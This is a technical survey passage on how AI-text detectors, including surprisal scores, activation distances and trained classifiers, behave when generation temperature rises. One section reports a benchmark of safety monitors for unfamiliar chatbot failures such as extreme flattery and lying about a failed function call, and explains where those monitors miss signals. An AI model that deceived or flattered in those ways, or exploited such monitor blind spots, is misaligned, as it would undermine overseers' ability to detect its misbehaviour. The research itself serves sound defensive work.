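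### Earlier tests of temperature

The detectors that preceded these results were developed mostly on text that was too predictable. DetectGPT rewrites a passage and checks whether its probability falls. T5, a model that fills in gaps, replaces two-word spans until it has changed about 15% of the words, and the detector repeats this up to 100 times. If x is the passage and x̃ a rewritten version, the score is

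log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

A high score suggests that a machine wrote the text, because generated text is thought to lie near a local peak of the model's probability. Mitchell and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.97 on news, compared with 0.83 for mean log-probability and 0.87 for log-rank. They tested plain sampling at T = 1, top-k sampling with k = 40 and top-p sampling with p = 0.96, but no temperature above 1. At higher temperatures this score should also reverse, because T5 would replace stray words with ones that fit, raising the text's probability.

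*DetectLLM* introduced the ratio of surprisal to log-rank:

LRR = Σ Sᵢ / Σ log rᵢ

A high ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. Averaged over seven generators at T = 1, the ratio's AUROC (on a scale of 100) was higher than that of log-rank alone by 2.2 points for news, 8.3 for Wikipedia paragraphs and 1.3 for stories. In the tail example, the ratio falls from 1.87 at T = 0.9 to 1.51 at T = 1.0 and 1.42 at T = 1.2. It changes less and less as rare tokens make up more of the text, so it may be a weak signal at high temperatures even if a low ratio is treated as the sign of a machine.

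Bao and colleagues tested Fast-DetectGPT on text from five open models. Its AUROC averaged 0.989 when the model that generated the text also scored it. In a separate test of sampling settings, they used a temperature of 0.8, again below the crossing.

Their main result, that machine text typically scored around 3 and human text close to 0, is hard to reconcile with plain sampling at T = 1. If a model samples from its full distribution at T = 1 and then scores its own text, each token's expected surprisal equals the entropy, so the numerator of the score averages exactly zero in any context.

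Truncation would explain the discrepancy. If surprisal has a standard deviation of 2.5 per token, a score of 3 over 200 tokens requires the average surprisal to be 0.53 below the entropy. If the entropy is 2.8, removing a tail that holds 8% of the probability and has an average surprisal of 9 lowers the average surprisal to 2.26, a drop of 0.54. Garcés Arias's team found that about 8% of human tokens lie outside the top 50, so a moderate top-k limit in the sampling software would be enough.

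The same explanation may apply to the samples that Mitchell and colleagues describe as coming from the raw distribution. Those samples were mostly more predictable than human text, whereas Holtzman's team found GPT-2 samples at T = 1 more surprising than human text. Early results labelled T = 1 are therefore doubtful as a control for experiments on raised temperature.

Several more recent tests also stay on one side of the crossing:

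- *Learn-to-Distance* (2026) tests a trained detector on six temperatures from 0.01 to 1.0. Training on three of them and testing on the other three gave nearly the same AUROC as training and testing on the same ones.
- *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human--LLM Coauthored Text* (2026) compares methods on text from Grok 4.1 at T = 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and reports that their ranking stayed largely the same.

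Both results show robustness to temperature only within those ranges.

*Benchmarking the Detection of LLMs-Generated Modern Chinese Poetry* (2025) does include temperatures above T = 1. Poems from four models were hardest to detect at T = 1.5. Excluding a trained classifier that temperature hardly affected, the detectors did 5.9% better on average at T = 0.7 than at T = 1.5, and 8.7% better at T = 0. Detection declined gradually as temperature rose, whereas it collapsed in the Llama data. Widely used chat models such as GLM-4, one of the four, have been post-trained, so their text may only have been approaching the crossing even at T = 1.5.

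### Scores built on rare tokens

Raising the temperature mainly changes how often rare tokens appear, so a score that focuses on them should change strongly with temperature. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a score in *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection*, but for a different reason. They argue that common phrases, which people and models write alike, dilute a score averaged over all tokens.

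Their score, called Uncertainty, has four steps:

1. Compute the log-probability of every token under the scoring model.
2. Keep the positions with the lowest log-probabilities. A share of about 15% worked best.
3. Average the log-probabilities at those positions (the local part), and average the Rényi entropy of the model's predictions there (the global part).
4. Add the two averages with weights β and 1 − β.

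Rényi entropy generalises ordinary entropy with a setting α:

H_α = (1 / (1 − α)) · log Σ p(w)^α

When α is below 1, unlikely tokens get more weight, and as α approaches 1, the measure becomes ordinary entropy. A second version, Uncertainty++, normalises the local part much as Fast-DetectGPT does. It samples alternative tokens at every position, computes the same lowest-15% average for them, subtracts the expected value and divides by the standard deviation.

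The preliminary measurements supported the focus on rare tokens. On news text from Llama 3, the gap in log-rank between human and machine writing was 1.59 at low-probability positions but 0.45 at high-probability ones.

In the main test, GPT-J, an older model, scored continuations from twelve generators. The Uncertainty method reached an average AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.865 for the best earlier method that needs no sampling. Uncertainty++ reached 0.932, compared with 0.915 for the best earlier sampling method and 0.856 for Fast-DetectGPT. When the generator scored its own text, Uncertainty++ reached 0.991 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.979.

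Most of the benefit of Uncertainty++ comes from the local part of the score. On Reddit posts, the full score had an AUROC of 0.956. This fell to 0.889 when it used all tokens instead of the rarest, to 0.638 without the log-probabilities, and only to 0.947 without the entropy. Selecting rare tokens also improved older scores when GPT-Neo was the generator, adding 24.5 points to mean log-probability, 19.0 to log-rank and 4.2 to Fast-DetectGPT.

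These gains may partly reflect truncation, which removes very unlikely tokens, because the score counts a shortage of such tokens as a sign of machine text. Untruncated text above T = 1 has too many of them, so the local part of the score should reverse. It should also change more than an average over the whole text. If three of the rarest tokens in a 100-token text each rise by 6 in surprisal, the mean rises by 0.18 over the whole text but by 1.2 over the rarest 15 tokens. The average over 15 tokens is also noisier, so detection would improve less than these figures suggest.

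A high value of either part of the score, log-probability or entropy, counts as evidence of a machine. At a raised temperature, log-probabilities fall while entropy tends to rise as the context becomes stranger. Adding the two could therefore cancel some of the signal, so it would be better to keep them separate.

Guo and colleagues prove that Rényi entropy is more stable than log-probability under small changes. If an unlikely token's probability falls by a factor γ, its log-probability falls by log γ, which has no upper limit, while the entropy changes only by a bounded amount. The proof covers a change to one prediction, but not a text in which earlier stray words have already altered every later prediction.

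Uncertainty and Uncertainty++ were also tested on research abstracts that GPT-5 generated with different settings for temperature, top-p and a penalty on repeated words. They beat the corresponding earlier methods by 7.5 and 11.6 points on average, and stayed relatively stable as the penalty increased. Because GPT-5 is a post-trained model, these results don't show how the scores behave on text sampled without truncation from a base model at temperatures above 1.

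Another approach is to detect the rescaling that follows a change of temperature. *TempTest* (Kempton, Burrell and Cheverall, 2025) describes a detector that uses this effect and is designed to work without knowledge of the generator. In the four-token example, the rescaling divides by Z, which is 0.75 at T = 0.8 and 1.23 at T = 1.2. Where one token is certain, Z is 1 at every temperature, so the size of the correction varies from one position to the next.

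Z also appears in the previous section's likelihood ratio for a perfect model. In the four-token example, a token with surprisal S contributes −0.25 · S + 0.29 at T = 0.8 and 0.17 · S − 0.21 at T = 1.2. Because S has opposite signs in the two formulas, a surprising token is evidence of a human at T = 0.8 but of a machine at T = 1.2. A detector can add up the ratio over the passage at both temperatures and keep the larger total, so nobody has to choose a sign in advance. The threshold still has to be set from real texts, because actual models are imperfect even at T = 1.

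## Scoring by activations

A surprisal score reduces each token to a single number. A detector can instead score the activations, which hold thousands of numbers for each token. The idea is that unfamiliar text produces activations that familiar text rarely produces. Builders usually fit the detector to real text alone, so they shouldn't have to decide beforehand whether sampled text will be too predictable or too surprising.

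### From activations to a distance

1. Choose a scoring model and one of its layers. Early layers may be a poor choice. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RepreGuard*, found that human and machine texts looked much alike up to about layer 11 and differed more from there on.

2. Pool the token vectors, so that a passage of any length becomes one vector. Most detectors average them. A single token's vector can also stand for the passage, but in a model that reads from left to right it has to be a late token, because the first token's vector can't reflect anything that comes after it.

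3. Fit the in-distribution set. Run the real continuations through the model, then compute the mean μ of their pooled vectors and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together.

4. Measure how far the vector z of a new passage lies from the fitted set. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

A high value suggests unfamiliar text. (Strictly, this is the square of a distance, but squaring doesn't change the ranking.)

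Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2.83 from the mean, but the Mahalanobis formula gives 4.2 for the first and 80 for the second. In the real texts the two numbers nearly always rise and fall together, so (2, 2) is a slightly extreme example of an ordinary text, while (2, −2) breaks the pattern. For these points, the formula divides the squared length, 8, by the variance in the direction of the point, which is 1.9 for (2, 2) and 0.1 for (2, −2).

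Half of this distance, plus a constant, is the surprisal of z under a normal distribution fitted to the real texts. The detector therefore still uses a probability score, but for the activations of a whole passage instead of its words.

Real activations have far more than two dimensions. In Qwen3-4B, for example, they have 2,560, so the covariance matrix has about 3.3 million separate entries to estimate. If there are fewer texts than dimensions, the matrix has no inverse, and developers add a small constant to its diagonal or collect more texts.

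The other difficulty is noise. An in-distribution text has an average distance equal to the number of dimensions. If the activations are normally distributed, the distance has a standard deviation of about 72 at 2,560 dimensions. If sampling moved every text by five standard deviations of the activations along one direction, the average distance would rise by only 25.

| Dimensions | AUROC of the distance |
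|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.87 |
| 2,560 | 0.60 |

A score that used only the affected direction would have an AUROC above 0.999 in all three cases. The distance does worse because it weights every direction equally after adjusting for variance. Keeping only the 100 directions in which real text varies most would help if the shift lay in one of them, but would otherwise discard the shift.

### Comparing with a background

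Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tried to detect when a summarisation or translation model had received text unlike its training data. They trained the summarisation model on BBC news and found that perplexity was a poor signal. Perplexity distributions for familiar and unfamiliar sources overlapped heavily, and summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles had lower perplexity than summaries of BBC articles.

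They proposed a relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a background set drawn from many sources:

RMD(z) = MD(z; real texts) − MD(z; background)

In two dimensions, suppose the real texts centre on (0, 0) and the background on (3, 0), with variance 1 in every direction. A text at (0, 4) has a squared distance of 16 from the real texts and 25 from the background, so its relative distance is 16 − 25 = −9. A text at (3, 0) has squared distances of 9 and 0, so its relative distance is +9. The text at (0, 4) is the more unfamiliar by plain distance but the more familiar by relative distance, because it does not differ from the real texts in the direction of the background.

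The table gives AUROCs for scores computed on the model's output. The first three rows are summaries and the last two are translations.

| Unfamiliar source | Perplexity | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| 38 news publishers | 0.665 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Computing texts | 0.343 | 0.900 | 0.951 |
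| Legal texts | 0.392 | 0.482 | 0.355 |

Every score failed on the legal texts. The researchers suggest that one reason is their overlap in single words with the training data, which was the largest of all the translation test sets (48.8%). This somewhat supports the claim that text with familiar surface features is scored as familiar.

The failure of perplexity applies less to sampled continuations. Ren and colleagues measured perplexity on output that the model had chosen as likely, which contained few improbable words. Raising the temperature adds improbable words, which perplexity measures directly. The result also depends on the model. When Hofmann and colleagues trained a similar translation model for 100,000 steps instead of 2 million, perplexity reached an AUROC of 0.913 on the computing texts, compared with 0.343 above.

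They also found that perplexity worked better for translation than for summarisation. They attribute this to a source sentence leaving a translator few choices, whereas an article has many good summaries, so uncertainty is normal when summarising. A passage has even more possible continuations than an article has summaries, which is a reason to expect scores based on uncertainty alone to be noisy.

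The relative distance may miss garbled text. In the two-dimensional example, a text at (1.5, 10) has a distance of about 102 from both sets, so its relative distance is 0, even though its plain distance is large enough to flag it. If high-temperature text is far from everything people write, subtracting the distance to a general background could remove much of the evidence.

A builder could instead fit the background to samples from the generator. Ren and colleagues did something similar for the output scores, fitting the main distribution to human reference texts and the background to the model's own output. But a detector fitted to generated text is a trained classifier, which the next section covers.

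### Averaging can hide an odd suffix

A normal prefix dilutes the effect of an odd suffix, as it does with any averaged score. The Mahalanobis distance shrinks the effect further because its formula squares the average's shift from normal text. The table assumes a 20-token suffix and a fixed covariance matrix.

| Prefix tokens in the average | Movement that remains | Excess distance that remains |
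|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 50% | 25% |
| 80 | 20% | 4% |
| 200 | 9% | 0.8% |

The last row somewhat overstates the loss because longer passages have steadier averages. If tokens varied independently, a detector fitted to 220-token passages would lose a factor of 11, not 121, compared with one fitted to 20-token suffixes. But a document's subject and style affect all its tokens together, and that part of the variation doesn't shrink with length, so the true loss is probably between those two factors.

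Pooling only the suffix avoids this loss when a long passage has a short odd ending, but it requires knowing where the suffix starts. The same loss still occurs when only a few words in the suffix are stray.

Averaging can fail completely even when every token is unusual. In an example from Hofmann and colleagues, each normal text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each unusual text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to (0, 0), so no detector that uses only the averages can separate them.

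Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the average with attention pooling. It learns a set of directions w and, for each one, gives token i a weight proportional to

exp(β · wᵀzᵢ)

The weights sum to 1 and are largest for tokens that lie far along w. The score is the squared difference between the weighted average along w and the same quantity for the whole collection of real texts, summed over all directions. With β = 0 and as many directions as dimensions, it becomes the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

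With w = (1, −1) and β = 1 in the example, both tokens of a normal text project to 0, so its pooled value is 0. The tokens of an unusual text project to 2 and −2, with weights of 0.98 and 0.02, so its pooled value is 1.93, which separates the two kinds of text.

The same mechanism can recover the signal from a short suffix. Suppose 200 prefix tokens project to 0 along some direction and 20 suffix tokens project to 4. The plain average is 0.36, but attention pooling with β = 1 gives 3.4. This works only if one of the learned directions is close to the affected one, and AP-OOD can learn its directions from real text alone. A large β also gives great weight to single extreme tokens, which human writing contains too.

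In tests with the BBC summariser, the gain was largest on CNN and Daily Mail articles, the hardest source. At a 95% true positive rate, the false positive rate on these articles fell from 74.2% with the best averaging method to 12.9%. On the model's summaries, the average AUROC over four sources was 0.964, compared with 0.860 for the Mahalanobis distance.

### The argument from style and syntax

One claim is that sampled continuations are hard to detect because they keep the style and syntax of the training data. This explanation applies better to pooled activations than to surprisal. An average over many tokens mainly reflects features of the whole passage, such as its subject, register and grammar. Real texts differ mostly in these features, so the features account for most of the variation in the fitted set. A continuation takes all of them from its prefix. Sampling adds some odd words,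 but each disturbs only a few vectors, and if the disturbance soon fades, the average hardly changes.

The argument that differences in subject and register hide the effect of sampling is incomplete even for fluent text. The Mahalanobis distance divides by variance, so a small shift in a direction where real text hardly varies can count for more than a large difference in subject. Subject and register therefore hide the effect only if sampling moves the activations in the same directions as they do, or if the shift is too small to stand out from the noise in thousands of other directions.

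At higher temperatures, the premise fails for some generators. At T = 1.3, Llama-3.2-3B writes nonsense that keeps neither the grammar nor the register of its prefix.

### Changes of domain and smaller changes

Experiments on ordinary text show how much the size of the shift matters. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) used RoBERTa, a language model that reads text in both directions, without further training. They compared the Mahalanobis distance with a nearest-neighbour score, which is the distance from a text to its k-th closest neighbour among the in-distribution texts. The last column shows the Mahalanobis distance after they trained the model to classify the in-distribution texts.

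| Shift | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts to film-review snippets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Full film reviews to snippets | 0.996 | 0.967 | 0.893 |
| Some news categories to others | 0.550 | 0.816 | 0.877 |

Detection was almost perfect when the domain changed, and the untrained model's vectors form a separate cluster for each domain. Within news, detection by Mahalanobis distance was close to chance. A fluent continuation is probably an even smaller change than the one in the last row, because it usually keeps the subject of its prefix as well.

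The nearest-neighbour score reached 0.816 using the same vectors as the last row, so the activations contain useful information. Part of the last row's failure therefore comes from describing the real texts by their means and a single covariance matrix.

Larger models may make small shifts easier to detect. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, averaged the token vectors of unmodified models and fitted one Mahalanobis distance without class labels. One test was to detect requests outside an assistant's known range of tasks. AUROC rose from 0.791 with BERT, an older model, to 0.856, 0.867 and 0.903 with Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. In another test, where the unfamiliar texts came from different collections, BERT already scored 0.965 and the largest Qwen3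 model scored 0.951.

They also tried a more elaborate score, which uses a small diffusion model trained on the vectors to measure how typical the region around each one is. On the second test, its AUROC was 0.764 with the smallest Qwen3 model and 0.949 with the largest, where it almost matched the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC. So with a weak scoring model, it is worth trying several distances before concluding that activations don't separate the texts. All of these shifts are between kinds of human-written text, so the results give little direct evidence about sampling.

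### Whether the effect of a rare word fades

The vectors after a stray word depend on how the model processes that word. If the disturbance to them shrinks by 10% with each token, about 73% of it remains after three tokens and 12% after 20. In the tail example from the section on making the test continuations, a tail token appears about once in 20 draws at T = 1 and once in three at T = 1.2. At this rate, the disturbance would mostly fade before the next stray word at T = 1, but most of it would remain at T = 1.2.

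*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) appears to support quick fading. It adapts two distance-based detectors to find wrong answers in a model's reasoning. One of them, fDBD, measures how far the last activations lie from the point where a different token would become the most likely. A small distance means that the model is uncertain.

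Random sampling can upset this measure by picking an unlikely token when the model was nearly certain of another. Liu and colleagues call such mismatches "short-lived" because the model soon becomes uncertain too, so its activations come to match the unlikely token. If they are right, the token's effect does not fade but spreads to the activations that follow, which should help a detector.

Their evidence is indirect. On a commonsense quiz, fDBD detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.693 at T = 0.2 and 0.692 at T = 1.0, compared with 0.635 and 0.627 for perplexity. Their explanation predicts stable scores, but the scores could also have been stable because stray tokens were too rare to matter in text from an instruction-tuned model at these temperatures. They did not test temperatures above T = 1.

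G. and Lindsey provide more direct evidence for the token immediately after a surprising one. They sorted the activations of Llama-3.1-70B by how surprising the latest token had been and averaged each group. The averages formed an ordered curve, so the activations encode surprise. Pushing the activations towards the high-surprise end of this curve raised the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing them towards the other end lowered it. Similar pushes along a corresponding curve for entropy had almost no effect.

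A detector could therefore measure surprise from the activations as well as from the probabilities. Surprise would be only one of thousands of influences on a general distance, but a score aimed at the right directions could detect it. It is less clear how long the effect lasts. He and colleagues found that a model can resume fairly normal writing after shuffled words, which suggests that the effect eventually fades, at least when no new errors arrive.

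### Activations do separate some machine text

If machine text had the same activations as human text, no method could separate the two by using them. *RepreGuard* shows that they do differ, at least for ordinary chatbot output. Chen and colleagues ran pairs of human and machine texts through Llama-3.1-8B and subtracted the activations of one from those of the other at every layer. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, then gave one direction P per layer. With h for a token's activations, the score of a text is the average of

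h · P

over all its tokens and layers. Training used 512 pairs at a time. The machine texts came from ChatGPT, Claude-instant, PaLM and Llama-2-70B, and the human ones were academic abstracts, news, stories and reviews. The average AUROC was 0.949, about six points above Binoculars, including tests on generators missing from the training pairs. Human texts mostly scored between −2 and 2 and machine texts between 0 and 8.

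*RepreGuard* does a different task from noticing unfamiliar text. It learns from labelled machine texts which activation direction to use, and so avoids the noise from thousands of irrelevant directions. The differences it finds between human and machine text may also come from the style of chat assistants, which a base model continuing a news story wouldn't share. In about the first 20 tokens, the activations for the two kinds of text were still largely similar, so even this evidence gives little reason to expect detection to work on very short suffixes.

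Chen and colleagues report that their detector is robust to various sampling methods. For this to hold for untruncated text sampled well above T = 1, the learned direction would have to reflect something other than low surprisal. If it mainly tracks predictability, such text should score like human text or even lower, because it is very surprising.

Zeng and colleagues used cosine distance to measure how widely the texts spread. This distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for unrelated ones and 2 for opposite ones.

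| Average cosine distance | Ordinary texts | Texts altered to evade detection |
|---|---|---|
| Between two machine texts | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Between two human texts | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Between a human and a machine text | 1.60 | 0.79 |

Machine text is the more compact group in both columns. However, the vectors come from a version of RoBERTa trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls texts of the same kind together and pushes other texts away. A distance of 1.60 means the two groups point in nearly opposite directions, probably because of this training. The same measurement on an unmodified language model could give quite different results.

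In the second column, two human texts are on average further apart than a human text and a machine text. This could happen if the machine texts sat inside the spread of the human ones. In that case, machine text would score as more typical than human text under a distance fitted to human text, and the AUROC would fall below 0.5. For example, if machine texts had the same mean as human texts but half the standard deviation in every direction, their average squared Mahalanobis distance would be a quarter as large.

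Raising the temperature makes samples more varied, so their activation distance could rise from below the human average to above it. Like surprisal, activation distance might then have its own crossing temperature, where the sample and human averages are equal. A detector would still need a lower threshold as well as an upper one, even if the distance were fitted to real text.

### How a model processes its own text

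When the scoring model also generated the text, it may process that text differently from other text. G. and Lindsey report that post-trained models have three to four times lower entropy on their own output than on other text. Part of this gap comes from comparing chat answers with web pages, so a test in which several models answered the same 20 questions is more informative. In that test, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct still had lower entropy on its own answers than on those of four other models. For models of this size, the difference was 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token.

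The effect depends strongly on the model:

- In models of about 2 billion parameters it was essentially absent, and it grew with size.
- The base version of Llama-3.1-70B had almost the same entropy on the instruction-tuned version's answers as on other models' answers.
- OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model with published checkpoints, showed the effect after its first stage of post-training, but only when the text was formatted as an assistant's answer. Without that format, entropy was higher on its own text than on other text. The next stage, training on preferences between answers, extended the effect to text in any format.

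A detector that used this signal on a document's continuation, with no chat format, would therefore need a large model trained beyond the first stage. It would not work for a small base model like Llama-3.2-3B.

The activations also differ between a model's own text and other text. When the researchers repeated the sorting by surprise and entropy, the curves for the two kinds of text lay in nearly orthogonal directions, so moving along one produced almost no movement along the other. This held when they kept the model and chat format the same and replaced only the assistant's answers with another model's.

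That is promising for a distance fitted to other people's text. If such text hardly varies in the directions that the model uses for its own, even a small movement in those directions would add a lot to the distance. But the researchers subtracted each curve's average before comparing the curves, so the result describes the directions in which the activations vary, not how far apart the two groups are. They didn't build a detector from it.

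**Survival at high temperature.** The low entropy depends at least partly on the model reading unsurprising tokens, and a raised temperature supplies surprising ones. The formula for entropy changes in the section on drift gives a rough condition. Under the chat format, entropy keeps falling as long as

a · (S − H) / H < −β

where S is the surprisal of the latest token, H is the entropy before it, and β is negative. If a were 0.1 and β were −0.02, tokens could be 20% more surprising than expected before entropy began to rise. A long tail would soon use up that margin. In the tail example, tokens drawn at T = 1.1 are on average three times as surprising as expected.

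So the signal probably persists while a post-trained model's text is fluent, because stray tokens are rare, and disappears as the text becomes garbled. A detector that identified the model's own text by its low entropy would then miss the garbled samples, which are the easiest to catch by their high surprisal.

G. and Lindsey found another signal that doesn't depend on surprise. They started Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answer with a few words on a topic it was unlikely to have chosen, then asked the model whether someone had written the opening. In five subject areas, the model gave the correct verdict a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. When they replaced the stored activations for the original question with those for a question about the inserted topic, the probability fell to 0.16 in one area and below 0.01 in the others. The information that changed the verdict lay outside the directions for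 surprise and entropy.

This suggests comparing the topic the model was set to write about with the topic that appeared. The comparison could still work at a raised temperature, but samples that stay on the expected topic would look like the model's own. It would detect text that someone inserted, which is a different task from detecting sampling.

### Distances in a safety monitor

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested whether such scores help to catch new kinds of misbehaviour by chatbots. Their benchmark is called MOOD. They trained a guard model, a classifier that labels conversations safe or unsafe, on data that deliberately excluded seven kinds of failure. They then added the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's last-layer activations, or the perplexity under a model trained on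 safe conversations, or both:

combined score = guard score + λ · unfamiliarity score

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, and set the threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations caused a false alarm.

They report that average recall, the share of unsafe conversations caught, rose from 39% to 45%. The average includes a set of familiar unsafe conversations, of which every version caught about 91%. The table, for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, also gives averages for the seven unfamiliar sets alone and for the three of them where the user's prompts were ordinary and only the responses were unusual.

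| Monitor | Published average | Seven unfamiliar sets | Three with ordinary prompts | False alarms on harmless Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 31.3% | 56.6% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 36.3% | 64.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 38.1% | 63.1% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 39.2% | 67.0% | 97.8% |

The sets with ordinary prompts resemble a real prefix followed by a sampled suffix, but their responses are unusual in content, such as extreme flattery, rather than in how the model sampled them. Adding the distance raised recall on these sets by 6.5 points, about as much as on the sets with unusual prompts. The distance therefore still helps when the opening is ordinary, but only modestly.

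The false alarms fit the pattern from the domain experiments. The distance flagged harmless conversations translated into Swahili almost every time, but on conversations with insecure code it raised recall only from 0% to 1.8%. Feng and colleagues found that perplexity worked when many tokens were unusual, as in flattery, but that averaging diluted the signal when only a few were, as when a chatbot lied about a single failed function call.

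Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the texts used for fitting cut the false alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. But a few stray examples can also change what counts as normal in unwanted ways. If some garbled machine text gets into a supposedly human collection, the detector may stop flagging garbled text.

Studies disagree about whether to take activations from a model before or after task-specific training. Feng's team got better results from the trained guard model than from the original. Uppaal and colleagues found the reverse for changes of domain, and detection got worse as training continued. In one case AUROC fell from 1.000 without training to 0.955 after one pass through the data and 0.919 after ten. Training tends to erase distinctions that the task doesn't need, and neither study's task required telling real text from sampled text, so an unmodified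 model seems the better starting point for detecting sampled continuations.

### Expectations above T = 1

None of these experiments fits a distance measure on real continuations and then applies it to continuations sampled from the same prefixes at T > 1, so any conclusion about that case is an inference from their results.

The closest comparison to fluent samples is the shift between news categories, where the Mahalanobis distance reached only 0.550. A plain distance on averaged activations should therefore do poorly on fluent samples, especially with short suffixes or a small scoring model. Nearest neighbours or attention pooling might do better.

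Text sampled without truncation from a small base model at T = 1.2 or above loses its grammar and register, so it is more like text from a different domain. Activation distance should separate it well, and the explanation based on style and syntax should no longer apply. But average surprisal already separates such text almost perfectly once its sign is set correctly, so activations may add little.

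Activations would be most useful near the temperature where average surprisal crosses the human level, somewhere around T = 0.9 to 1.05 for Llama-3.2-3B. Text sampled there is about as surprising on average as human text, but the surprising words may come in the wrong places, or a rare word may go unexplained after it is used. Activations could reflect such differences even when average surprisal doesn't. A builder can test this by comparing the AUROC of the distance with that of average surprisal at several temperatures in this range.

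## Training a classifier and setting its threshold

The scores in the last two sections mostly don't require examples of generated text. Anyone who has made a test set already has such examples and can train a classifier on them. The classifier learns from the labels whether generated texts are too predictable or too surprising, and training finds the few useful directions among thousands of activations. But a classifier learns whatever separates its two training sets, including differences unrelated to sampling.

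### What a trained classifier estimates

Builders usually start from a pretrained model such as RoBERTa. The model turns a passage into a vector, and an added layer turns the vector into a probability p that the passage is generated. Training adjusts the weights to reduce −log p on generated passages and −log(1 − p) on real ones. With equal numbers of both, the average loss for a passage x is lowest at

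p(x) = M(x) / (M(x) + H(x))

where M(x) and H(x) are again the probabilities that the generator and the real source produce x. It follows that p/(1 − p) equals M(x)/H(x), the likelihood ratio that the best possible detector uses. A real classifier only approximates this ratio, and M describes only the generated texts in the training set. If they all came from T = 0.8, the ratio may be badly wrong for text sampled at T = 1.2.

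A classifier trained on an equal mixture of temperatures estimates the average of the ratios for the separate temperatures. The table shows these ratios for the four-token example from the first section, with real text sampled at T = 1. Each text has 400 tokens and the average surprisal for its temperature. A ratio above 1 indicates generated text.

| Text | Ratio, trained at T = 0.8 | Ratio, trained at T = 1.2 | Ratio, trained on both |
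|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Sampled at T = 0.8 | 50 | 0.0008 | 25 |
| Sampled at T = 1.2 | 0.00006 | 6.6 | 3.3 |

An ideal classifier trained at T = 0.8 assigns a much lower ratio to text sampled at T = 1.2 than to real text, so it would confidently label the T = 1.2 text human. Training on both temperatures halves each correct ratio but removes this error.

### Transfer between temperatures

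Dubois and colleagues ran this experiment with RoBERTa and their Llama-3.2-3B texts. They trained a separate classifier for each sampling setting, always with the same human texts, and tested each classifier on texts from every setting. The table gives average accuracies. Half of the texts in each test set were human-written, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Trained on | Tested below T = 1 | Tested at T = 1 | Tested above T = 1 | Tested on all settings |
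|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below T = 1 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| T = 1 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Above T = 1 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Mixture of all settings | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The classifiers trained above T = 1 missed nearly all the text from lower temperatures. Their accuracy was 0.95 on text from above T = 1, so they labelled at least 90% of the human texts correctly. Because every test used the same human texts, their accuracy of 0.52 at lower temperatures implies a recall, the share of generated texts caught, of only 4% to 14%. By the same reasoning, the classifiers trained below T = 1 caught 26% to 36% of the texts from above it.

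The classifier trained at T = 1 also worked well at higher and lower temperatures. It scored 0.99 above T = 1 because the stray words in samples at T = 1 become more common as the temperature rises. Its 0.88 below T = 1 is more surprising, because those texts are more predictable than human writing, while samples at T = 1 are less predictable. The classifier must therefore have used something besides surprisal, possibly a real weakness of the generator, such as poor coherence, or an accidental clue. For example, the T = 0.9 abstract from the first section opens with "(free access)", and the T = 0.5 one repeats its prompt. Removing such leftovers and retraining would show how much they matter.

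A mixture of mostly fluent text is less reliable. When Dubois and colleagues trained a classifier on the settings closest to human diversity, which included T = 1, accuracy averaged 94% but fell to 87% at T = 1.2 and 80% at T = 1.3. Training at T = 1 alone had given better accuracy at these higher temperatures. Most of the texts in the mixture were truncated and fluent, so the classifier may have learned to rely on signs of fluent machine prose that are missing from the nonsense generated at higher temperatures.

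Other studies have found little effect of temperature, but mostly at or below T = 1. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) tested a classifier based on simple features, such as vocabulary variety, on text from Llama-3.1-8B. The classifier's accuracy was 82.2% at T = 0.3, 80.7% at T = 0.7 and 79.5% at T = 1.0.

The detector in *Learn-to-Distance* also performed well at temperatures absent from its training, but these were interleaved with the training temperatures. Each was within 0.2 of a training temperature, and none was above 1.

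The detector has a language model rewrite each text and measures how much the log-probability per token changes. A small change suggests that a machine wrote the text. Text sampled above T = 1 can be garbled by stray, unlikely words. The rewriting model would probably replace these with likelier ones, causing a large change, so the detector could mistake the text for human writing.

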